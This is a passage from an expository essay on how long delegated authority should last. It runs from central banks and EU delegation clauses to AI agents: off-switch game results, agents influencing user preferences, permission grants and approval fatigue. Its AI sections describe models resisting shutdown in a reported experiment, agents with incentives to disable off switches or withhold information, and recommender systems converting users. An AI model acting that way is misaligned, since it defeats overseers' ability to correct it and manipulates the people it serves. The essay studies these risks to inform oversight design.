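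Congress can't easily reclaim the powers it delegated. A president would probably veto a law that reduced presidential power, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. Congress may therefore be unable to end the delegation, even though the agent has lost the independence from the president that it was supposed to have. Most models of delegation exclude this outcome because they assume that an agent has either both independence and authority or neither.

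The Congressional Research Service lists some weaker options for Congress. Congress could require a minimum number of an agency's members to be present before the agency acts, and the Senate could then stop the agency by refusing to confirm new members. Congress could also require more than a simple majority for decisions, so that at least one member from the minority party has to agree. Both rules limit what the agency may do, much as a delegation set does, and make it slower, but neither protects anyone's term.

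Early central banks in the United States show what can happen when a legislature lets a grant of authority expire. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and let the charter expire in 1811. Financial trouble after the War of 1812 changed many minds, and Congress created a Second Bank in 1816. In 1832 President Jackson vetoed an extension of its charter and then easily won re-election. Congress did not try again for almost 80 years. The Supreme Court blames Jackson's campaign in no small part for the financial panics in between.

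If that history is right, the country made a mistake by delegating too little. That history comes from judges explaining why central banks should be independent, not from an estimate of what a Third Bank would have achieved. By another standard, the term worked well in 1832, since its expiry gave voters a chance to end an arrangement many had come to dislike, whether or not ending it was wise.

### A grant that renews itself

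The European Union often sets an end date for delegated powers but lets them continue unless somebody objects. Under Article 290 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a law may authorise the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts. The law must state the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The Commission can then update a technical annex, for example, without repeating the full legislative process.

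The EU institutions agreed on standard wording for clauses that delegate power to the European Commission in the 2016 *Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making*. Lawmakers can delegate for an indefinite period, for a fixed number of years, or for a fixed number of years with tacit renewal. With tacit renewal, the Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends. The delegation then continues for the same length of time unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends.

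The choice between expiry and tacit renewal matters because busy legislatures may not act on what they want. Suppose that when the period ends, Parliament and the Council each have an 80% chance of wanting the delegation to continue and a 50% chance of acting on what they want, all independently. Both want it to continue 64% of the time. Under tacit renewal, the delegation continues unless either institution acts to stop it. It then continues 81% of the time, and in 17% of all cases it continues even though at least one institution wants it to end. If it expires unless both act to renew it, it continues only 16% of the time, and in 48% of all cases it lapses even though both want it to continue.

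If preferences have drifted so far that each institution has only a 40% chance of wanting to continue the delegation, expiry works better than tacit renewal. Tacit renewal continues an unwanted delegation in 33% of cases, while expiry ends a wanted one in 12%. The default should therefore depend on how much the principal expects its wishes to change and on which mistake would be worse.

The standard clauses also let Parliament or the Council revoke the delegation at any time, and object to an individual measure before it takes effect. The Commission is therefore not an independent agent when it uses these powers, and the five years that a law may specify don't protect it as a fixed term protects a central banker. The end date mainly obliges the Commission to account for its use of the power. Tacit renewal adds little legal control, because Parliament or the Council can already revoke the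 delegation, but it makes lawmakers more likely to review a power they might otherwise forget.

### Whether field data can show over-delegation

Showing that a term is too long for society requires knowing which term society would prefer, and no official statistic records this. Under the simple formula, a seven-year term is best if an appointment costs 24.5 times the yearly variance of preference drift, and a 14-year term is best if it costs 98 times as much as that variance. Replacing a central banker may be four times as costly, relative to drift, as replacing a trade commissioner. Without separate estimates of appointment cost and drift, any term a legislature has chosen can be made to look ideal.

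Attempts to remove an agent also don't show whether the term is right for society. In the two-party example, society gained from delegating to the governing party's agent for one period, but the rival party would have wanted to remove the agent because it expected to lose 19 in that period with the agent and 11.5 without. Trump's dismissal of Slaughter shows what one president wanted from the Federal Trade Commission, but not whether a seven-year term was too long. Dziuda and Pflueger's data are similarly limited because they link strict central bank mandates to election results, not to the term society would choose.

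The votes on governors' terms come closest to a direct measurement. A voter who follows the simple formula prefers four years to two if the loss from a change of governor is more than four times the yearly variance of drift, and prefers four years to eight if the loss is less than 16 times that variance. An electorate that approved four years and turned down eight would therefore have an ideal term between about 2.8 and 5.7 years. If a government had chosen eight years for such an electorate, the term would arguably have been too long by the voters' own standard.

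But voters may be wrong about what a longer term would do, and their answers can change. In half the states that eventually adopted four-year terms, voters had rejected the idea at least once before, according to Cipullo and colleagues. Politicians seem keener than voters on longer terms. Legislators in at least 26 states have proposed longer terms for themselves since 2000, and Titiunik reports that none of the proposals had succeeded by the time of her study. Hefeker's model predicts a gap in this direction, but legislators' desire to keep their jobs for longer would explain it without any insurance motive.

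Voters have rarely had a similar say over central bankers or regulators. A survey could tell them who would make the appointment and how hard it would be to reverse, then ask them to choose between terms of different lengths. Their answers would be less reliable than real votes, but they would give a benchmark for over-delegation that does not depend on the government's own choice.

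## Formal results on delegation to AI systems

A government may appoint a central banker whose aims differ slightly from its own because that person knows more about inflation. Formal work on delegating to AI systems studies a similar tradeoff. Most of it is about whether an AI agent should receive authority at all, or whether it would give the authority back when asked. Models of term length address how long the authority should last, but several of their assumptions fail when the agent is software.

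### When an imperfect agent is good enough

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by how close its beliefs are to the truth (accuracy), how closely its aims match the principal's (value alignment), and which problems and options are open to it (reach). The agent's reach may be larger than the principal's own. The principal is uncertain about all three, and delegates if she expects a better result than from deciding herself.

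A very demanding test is whether she would hand over any decision whatever. Suppose that she and the agent want the same things and differ only in what they believe. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she would then delegate every decision exactly when she has "total trust" in the agent. For any quantity X and any threshold t, this means

E_principal[X, given that E_agent[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

where E stands for a party's expectation. An investor who hears that her adviser expects a return of at least 5%, and still expects only 3% herself, does not totally trust the adviser. There is then some investment decision that she would rather make alone.

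If the principal and the agent may also have different aims, the condition covers preferences as well as beliefs. If the principal would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. Suppose there is one exception, where she would choose A and the agent would choose B. If the agent were then given a choice between A and B that mattered only when the agent had those beliefs and aims, she would do better by choosing for herself. One exception therefore rules out delegating everything, provided that the decisions she might delegate are varied enough to include such a choice.

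This result holds regardless of the size of the disagreement. A travel assistant might share all its user's beliefs but value an hour saved at $21 instead of the user's $20. It fails the test because it would pay $20.50 to save an hour, a net loss of 50 cents for the user. So near-perfect alignment is the right standard for handing over everything, but we can't tell how much a principal would lose just from knowing that an assistant falls short of it.

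### A bet on rain

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, as Herrmann and colleagues show with a bet on the weather. The bet costs x dollars and pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent's estimate is either 60% or 40%, and she doesn't know which. She does know that it will certainly rain if the estimate is 60% and certainly won't if it is 40%, so the agent is far too cautious. Both care only about the money.

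| Price of the bet | Principal's average gain if she decides | Her average gain if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $0.45 | $0.05 | $0.275 |
| $0.50 | 0 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of $0.50, for example, the agent accepts only when it thinks rain is more likely than not. That happens half the time, and she makes $0.50 each time. She doesn't lose by delegating at any price, so she should hand over this decision without knowing the price.

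Yet the two can disagree strongly. If the price is $0.90 and the agent thinks the chance of rain is 60%, it refuses the bet. If the principal had known the agent's opinion, she would have accepted and made a certain 10 cents. This disagreement matters if the bet is changed slightly, so that it is cancelled unless the agent thinks rain is more likely than not. The principal would now accept at $0.90 and gain 5 cents on average, because she pays only when it is sure to rain. The agent would still refuse, so she should make this decision herself.

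### Trading accuracy against aims

Herrmann and colleagues also describe a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Alice would open it, for an average of 2. Bob can first look into another box, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he shared her aims, his choices would give her an average of about 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to value every payoff 4 too high or 3 too low, which lowers her average to about 1.92. His better information adds about 0.33 to her average, but his different aims subtract about 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

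An agent's reach can matter more than its beliefs or aims. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and aims, but she can reach only three boxes and he can reach five. The two extra boxes are good ones and raise the average gain from 0.67 to 1.9, so Alice should hire Bob for any fee up to about 1.23. But an agent with more reach may also run into worse problems than the person delegating would have faced, and then even perfect alignment may not justify delegating. The figures here are average payoffs. Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also penalises missed gains, which can produce a different ranking, though it doesn't in these two examples.

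The examples concern one decision at a time and a principal whose preferences stay the same. Standing authority covers decisions that nobody has listed in advance, and a longer term includes more of them, so the principal comes closer to delegating everything. Preference drift also reduces the agent's advantage. Suppose a user has little time to think, and their own choices miss what they want by an average squared distance of 4, while an AI agent's choices miss by 1. If drift adds 0.5 per period to the agent's figure, its advantage is gone after six periods, even though it does the work as well as before.

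Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn when to delegate by trying both options repeatedly and comparing the results. They add that this is less suitable when the stakes are high. The principal would also have to discount old results if their preferences drift, since those results reflect how well the agent gave them what they wanted at the time.

### The off-switch game

Much of the formal work on AI agents that are unsure what people want goes back to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee can't fetch it once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it doesn't otherwise care about surviving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal could remove that reason.

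In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know U, and the person does. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0. A sensible person allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. The gain from deferring, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is

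E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If an action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −2, a robot that acts alone yields 0.5 on average. Deferring to a person yields 1.5, a gain of 1, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative if the person chooses rationally, and is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

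In delegation terms, the off switch is an override that the principal can use without penalty, and the agent decides whether to keep it working. Human officials don't have this choice, since a central banker can't disable the Treasury's legal powers.

The gain from deferring shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they give the wrong answer with probability e, deferring yields 1.5 − 2.5e, so the robot does better by acting alone when e is above 40%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. Such a robot would accept correction more readily but would be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

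### Reasons an uncertain agent might not defer

Deference is less robust than the 40% in that example suggests. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for its user and thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by not asking. An error rate of 1.2% is plausible, because people misspeak and sometimes deceive themselves about what they want.

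The more confident the assistant is, the fewer errors it takes for it to stop deferring. This is a problem because the off-switch game was supposed to protect people when designers get an agent's goals wrong. If designers also get its confidence wrong, that protection may fail when people most need it. Carey (2017) made the related point earlier, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that a programmer's mistake in specifying the possible goals can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command.

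Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. At an error rate of 2%, asking and then obeying is worth slightly less than 40, while asking with the freedom to ignore the answer is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book either way. An agent can therefore be willing to listen to its principal but unwilling to obey.

An agent may not tell its principal everything it knows, even if the principal never makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which one the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

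| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user must decide based on the operating system alone and allows the code only on the new system, which gives an average result of 1. The pair does better if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, which raises the average to 1.75. The worst outcome of running old code is only −1.

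If the assistant told the user which code it has, the user could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues confirm that full communication lets the user decide everything, but limited communication can make the assistant defer less often than no communication would. Giving the user more information can also make the assistant defer less often.

Asking also takes up the person's time. As Garber and colleagues note, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result holds only if giving feedback places no burden on the person. In the hotel example, the gain from asking is only 0.5, so even a small nuisance to the user outweighs it.

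*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for many kinds of irrational behaviour, and makes deference depend on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the person's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version for modelling an irrational person as someone trying to minimise their own utility, which few people do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single reward can't guarantee all the standard conditions for an agent that accepts correction. Instead of relying mainly on uncertainty, it proposes separate objectives in a strict order, with safety ahead of the task. This approach is closer to the fixed limits of a delegation set than to the off-switch game, where obedience depends on the agent's estimate of whether obeying is worthwhile.

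### Drift makes asking more valuable

The off-switch game has a single round, and the person's preferences don't change. Extending it to include preference drift, which these papers do not do, suggests that a well-designed agent could set its own expiry date. Suppose the agent's belief about an action's value to the user is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 0.25, and drift adds 0.25 to the variance in each period since the user last gave instructions.

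| Periods since the last instructions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.40 |

If being asked lowers the user's payoff by 0.1 through lost time and annoyance, the agent should act alone for the first three periods and start asking in the fourth. Nobody has to set that date in advance, but the agent must know how fast the user's wishes change. An agent that assumes they never change will see no more reason to ask after fifteen periods than in the first, so an externally imposed limit on its term is worth having.

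### Preferences that the agent can change

An agent that follows its principal's current wishes seems to solve the problem of drift. In the two-party example, an agent that kept up with public opinion could stay indefinitely. But this approach can go wrong when the agent can influence those wishes, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains.

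The usual mathematical model of an AI agent's task scores each action with a fixed reward function. In an extended version, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which may change by itself or because of what the agent does. For example, a recommendation system might be able to turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy-theory recommendation scores −100 because the user dislikes it, but each later one scores +100 because he now likes them. An agent that maximises the total score, with each recommendation scored by the user's preferences at the time, will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

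Judging every action by the user's original preferences would prevent this, but only for a user whose original preferences are sensible. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the agent will keep him that way, and will try to convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Officials in most of the earlier models have no such way to change the principal back.

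Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that the agent tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Excuses any influence that the person comes to approve of |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
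| Those the person would have developed without the agent | Gives up on helping people to develop better ones, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves the agent unable to do anything |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Makes the agent less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| Those of one version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
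| Those of every version the person might become, with none worse off than without the agent | Often allows only inaction |

They also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, an agent maximising satisfaction at each moment will have an incentive to influence people if it plans far enough ahead. Influence takes effort at first and brings benefits later, like the long-term projects that Argentine legislators took on when they drew longer terms. This is a possible argument for short terms, but an agent's authority can last much longer than its plans. For example, a user can give a year's authority to an agent that handles each email without regard to the next. Planning only a short way ahead can also cause problems, because an agent that does so may use clickbait, which works immediately, and ignore the later loss of trust.

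### Slower drift, and drift that should count

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a milder kind of influence, in which a personal assistant reflects its user's past values back at them. Circumstances change steadily, and the user learns from experience and adapts. The assistant keeps a record of the user's values, updates it gradually, and pulls the user towards it. For one user and one assistant, the user ends up behind circumstances by

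speed of change × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and w is how fast the user learns. With their default values (α and λ of 0.1, w of 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the user would be 20 steps behind. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24.

The assistant's record is only 10 steps behind the user, however strongly the assistant pulls. The user notices this small gap but not the large one, so they keep trusting the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Their model can't show how common the problem is, because it assumes that the assistant pulls people towards their past values and that circumstances determine which values serve people best. They do not claim that adapting is always morally right.

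*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which changes in people's moral judgements an AI system should follow, and suggests that the answer depends on what caused them. There is more reason to follow a change that happens because someone has thought harder about the case than one that happens because they skipped some of the information. Gersbach, Jackson and Tejada's two measures of welfare raised the same difficulty about elections. With an AI agent, the agent's own influence may also cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system's success in satisfying the preferences people express doesn't show whether it respects their agency or has shaped what they want.

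### Cheap software and scarce attention

No published model combines these results with the choice of a term, so the comparison in the rest of this section is original reasoning. It applies the earlier illustrations to AI agents and tests the illustrations' assumptions one at a time.

Replacing software may take minutes, compared with months for a central banker. In the simple formula for the best term, with a yearly drift variance of 1, cutting the appointment cost, K, from 8 to 0.08 shortens the best term from four years to about five months. The user can also realign the existing software with new instructions instead of replacing it.

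But someone has to work out what those instructions should be. If a proper review takes attention worth 1.92, K is 2 and the best term is two years. The price of software then hardly matters, and the best term depends on how long a person takes to reconsider what they want.

Very short terms also make people more likely to approve renewals without thinking. Suppose a user must renew an agent's authority every month but really reviews it only one time in four, at random. The loss from outdated instructions is twice what it would be with a proper review every four months, although the user does the same number of real reviews. The loss is higher because the gaps between real reviews vary in length, and a few long gaps cause most of it.

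### Authority that the user can revoke

A person who gives an AI agent access to their email can usually revoke it at any time. Such an agent has no independence by the definition used for central bankers, and its term only limits how long it can act without renewed permission.

A fixed term is useful because users don't notice every mismatch at once. If they did, they could revoke authority as soon as it stopped serving them. Such a term provides less predictability than a central banker's, since nobody can rely on decisions that the user may withdraw tomorrow. This is a small loss for most individuals, but it may matter more to a firm whose suppliers plan around its AI agent's orders.

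Revocation works only if the agent stops when told to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen AI models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow it reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

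Thorstad considers this weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, and most of the thirteen models showed little resistance. The narrower lesson for ordinary delegation is that a revocation should explicitly override unfinished work, because an agent may otherwise put finishing the task first. The models date from 2025, so their rates don't show how newer agents behave.

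### An agent that changes during the term

Most term-length models let the principal's ideal point change but hold the agent's fixed. An AI agent's ideal point may change too, because its developer may release a new version during the term. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the term "stacked delegation" for an organisation delegating to a system whose limits an outside vendor sets and can change over time. The organisation can change its prompts and procedures but not the system's underlying training.

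Park compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after the training that instils the developer's values. That training made the model much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances justified a change. It also changed which stakeholders the model prioritized. A user's new instructions may therefore fail to realign an agent after preferences have drifted, and an update may change the agent's priorities in some other way.

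If updates move the agent's ideal point at random, they add to the mismatch just as preference drift does. When drift has a variance of 1 per period and updates add 3, the best term halves, from four periods to two if K is 8. If the developer announces its updates, it is better to let authority lapse whenever one arrives, so that the user reviews the agent when it has changed rather than on an arbitrary date. Some updates will correct a bias, and a user who kept the old version because it was predictable would miss the correction.

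### An agent that moves its principal

The formula for the best term also assumes that the agent does not affect how the user's preferences drift. Suppose an agent wants a policy at 2 and its user initially wants one at 0. If the agent gradually persuades the user to move to 1, the squared gap between them falls from 4 to 1. The agent is then a much better match for the user's new preferences, but it is no closer to the original ones.

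An assistant's influence over its user can also make a long term look justified. If the assistant slows its user's changes of mind, as in Tomašev and colleagues' model, the measured drift in preferences falls. The formula then gives a longer term, and the assistant has more time to slow those changes.

An expiry date doesn't solve the problem of an agent influencing its user's preferences, because the same user decides whether to renew. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining an agent on fresh preferences: someone whose preferences are already locked in may ask to stay that way. A better check would be to compare users with similar people who have not used the agent, or to ask users before the term begins which changes in themselves they would regard as a warning. Either would give a benchmark for over-delegation that the agent has not had a chance to influence.

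### Who needs insurance

In Hefeker's model, governments delegate too much because a rival may take over. Someone who lets an AI agent manage their calendar has no such rival. In the two-party example, when there is no distance between the parties, the government loses 3t in period t if it delegates and 1.5t if it doesn't, so it keeps the decision. An individual must have other reasons to delegate, usually the agent's accuracy or the time it saves. They may still delegate too much because they overrate the agent, but Hefeker's argument gives no reason to expect this.

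The user's later self is the nearest thing to a rival. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders some. She made the first request to guard against changing her mind. Unlike a governing party, she can't shift the loss onto an opponent, because she is the one who goes without the food if the assistant refuses.

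A government or a company's board may have the full insurance motive. A board that expects a hostile takeover could sign a ten-year contract that hands pricing to an AI system configured to its own preferences. A government that expects to lose an election could do the same with benefit decisions. The system would have to be hard to remove or reconfigure, because otherwise it would offer no more protection than a grant of authority that a successor can freely repeal. The insurance would come from a statute, a contract that is expensive to break, or the departure of the staff who used to do the work.

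If the system did stay in place, its steadiness would make it an attractive delegate. Suppose a human appointee's views wander after appointment, with a variance of 1 per period. The government in the two-party example would then want to delegate for three periods, compared with six for a perfectly steady agent, and society for none, compared with one. The steady agent is better for both, but it widens the gap between their preferred terms from three periods to five.

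That steadiness depends on who controls the updates. A successor who can't remove the system might still persuade or pay the developer to change it, and the developer might change it without being asked. A government that wanted to bind its successors would have to freeze the software as well as protect the system from removal, and nobody could then correct the system when circumstances changed.

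## How standing authority works in deployed AI agents

Most people who use an AI agent want it to keep working while they sleep but stop when they change their minds, so they give it standing authority that lasts until it expires or somebody withdraws it. Their aim differs from that of a government that wants to bind its successors.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, define the permission a user gives an AI agent to operate the user's own account with, say, an online shop. The user can revoke this permission, and the agent acts in the user's name and may do only what the user could already do by hand. The shop may still refuse to deal with software. In their model, letting platforms veto agents freely discourages people from investing in useful automation, while giving users an unconditional right to use agents leaves developers with too little reason to prevent harm to others.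 They favour certification, under which a platform must admit agents that meet set standards and may exclude the rest.

### What a grant contains

The table sets out a fairly complete grant for an invented case, an AI agent that buys advertising for a small firm.

| Part of the grant | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Create and edit campaigns on two websites, but never change payment details |
| Duration | Run every Monday until 31 March |
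| Spending limits | $200 per campaign and $1,000 per month |
| Conditions | A person must approve any campaign in a new country |
| Revocation | The owner can end the grant at any time |

The monthly limit matters because, with only the first limit, the agent could launch 50 campaigns and spend $10,000 without breaking a rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found two main unsolved problems: limiting accumulated actions and enforcing limits at the moment an agent acts. A monthly limit resembles the budgets in Frankel's model, but it restrains only an agent inclined to overspend.

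Grants in everyday products are often looser. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users approve a single action, click "don't ask again", write a rule that always allows certain commands, or bypass all checks. All but the first create standing authority. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents gave users continuing control over permissions, but few of the research systems let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted.

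### A long grant that issues short ones

How long a permission should last depends partly on the damage an agent could do with it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work that is easy to undo. In higher-stakes areas such as healthcare, an agent would have access only while a task required it, and a person might have to approve it first. An agent that passes part of a job to another agent would hand over only the permissions that part needs.

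Tomašev and colleagues also want permissions to end automatically if an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. Users could withdraw at any time, though some agreements might include an exit penalty. The penalty would give the agent a little of the protection that Lohmann's central banker has, because users would lose something by overruling it.

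*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a design that combines a long grant of authority with short ones. The owner signs a standing delegation that identifies the agent and sets its maximum scope, how often it runs and a fixed expiry date. The agent can't act on the delegation directly. Before each run, the system uses the delegation to issue a narrower, short-lived permission that refers to the owner's latest rules.

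If the advertising firm's owner bans a type of campaign on Sunday, the ban applies to Monday's run without a new grant. So the agent's instructions can be current even when the standing delegation is a year old. The simple formula for the best term assumes that nobody can update the agent, so mismatch grows throughout the term. Here, mismatch grows only while the owner fails to revise the rules. This makes a long grant less risky, but only if the owner keeps the rules up to date.

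Before each action, AgentBound checks the permission, the owner's rules and the website's description of what the action does, then applies the strictest of the three. An agent with a valid permission to launch a campaign must still wait if the owner's rules require a person to review the campaign first. Kaul and colleagues have published a plan for testing the design but no results.

### Permissions that outlast their reasons

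A grant of authority goes stale when the agent still holds it after the reason for giving it has gone. In the simplest case, the task has ended. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with the agent's authority.

The user's wishes may also change, and revoking the permission may not undo its effects. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that other AI agents may continue to act as if the user still consented, and that recipients may already have stored the user's data. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from stored copies of more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted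 them.

A grant of authority can become outdated even if neither the user nor the agent changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose owner authorized it on the assumption that markets would be normal. If markets are severely disrupted, the agent's limits should shrink. An order approved under the old limits may still be in a queue, so Shajari's system checks each order again just before it takes effect and rejects it if the limits have changed. Shajari has tested the system only with a simulated broker.

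Finally, the agent itself may change. A new model, a new tool or a stored memory can alter how it uses an old permission.

### Which changes should end a grant

Requiring fresh approval after every change would make agents tiresome to use, but ignoring changes would let a very different agent inherit the old one's authority. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose two separate limits, both fixed when the user makes the grant. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant may survive. The effect ceiling lists everything the agent could ever do under it. Below the ceiling, the authority in force can shrink freely, but it can grow only if the agent meets conditions set in advance. At any moment,

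authority in force = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

where ∩ means that only actions on both lists count.

Suppose a coding agent is at first allowed only to read files and run tests. Its ceiling also includes editing files, and its envelope allows it to gain new memories and move to new stages of the job, but not to switch to a new model.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent stores a note about how the tests work | The grant continues unchanged |
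| The agent meets the condition for editing | The agent may now edit files |
| The job moves on from editing to publishing the code | The grant continues, but publishing needs a new one |
| The developer replaces the model | The system suspends the grant, even for reading files |

In the third row, the agent is the same, but the job has moved from editing to publishing, which has more serious consequences. Zhang and Zhang therefore count a new stage of a job as one of six kinds of change that can make a grant stale.

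If a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action and never underestimates what an action can do, then provably no change in the agent can produce effects beyond what the user's grants allow. A good record can earn the agent more authority within that limit, but can't raise the limit. Even within the limit, the record is weak protection if the agent can produce the evidence itself, for instance by running its own tests.

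The proposal covers changes in the task and the agent but doesn't infer what the user wants, so a user who has lost interest in the project still has to remember to revoke the grant. An expiry date therefore still helps protect against changes in the user's preferences.

*Anumati* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's consent to the policies of a service it uses. The agent must consent again when the service changes its policy, when the agent's own capabilities change, or when a different person takes over as its principal. A central bank governor's term, by contrast, is supposed to survive a change of government.

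### When people stop reading the requests

Frequent approval requests can lead people to approve without thinking, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users can avoid this by turning off the requests, but that is unsafe in most situations.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how carefully people review permission requests. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

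The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a new setting, "auto mode", in which software, rather than the user, reviews each action. That software blocked 89% of the same commands.

People can therefore catch more dangerous actions when they are asked to review fewer. Suppose a session has 100 actions, one of them dangerous, and a person catches a dangerous action 17% of the time in the first 50 requests and 5% of the time after that. Someone who reviews all 100 actions has an 11% chance of catching it. If software instead picks ten actions for review, the person's chance is higher as long as the software includes the dangerous one more than about 65% of the time.

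For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' permission requests. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A system that turned a tired user's tenth "yes" into a permanent rule would create the kind of broad grant that the requests were meant to prevent.

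Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that people wrote themselves in advance blocked fewer unauthorized actions than either having people approve each action or having a model review them. People explicitly approved most of the unauthorized actions as they came up.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

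Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how much authority people give AI agents. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. Overriding the agent in this way is a good substitute for prior approval when the user can undo a mistake, as is often true in coding, but not when the agent has already sent an email.

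The pattern may partly reflect which people kept using the tool. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default, and some new users may not yet have found the setting that changes this.

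By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allowed some type of command. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed whole programming languages, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they evidently still examined some decisions.

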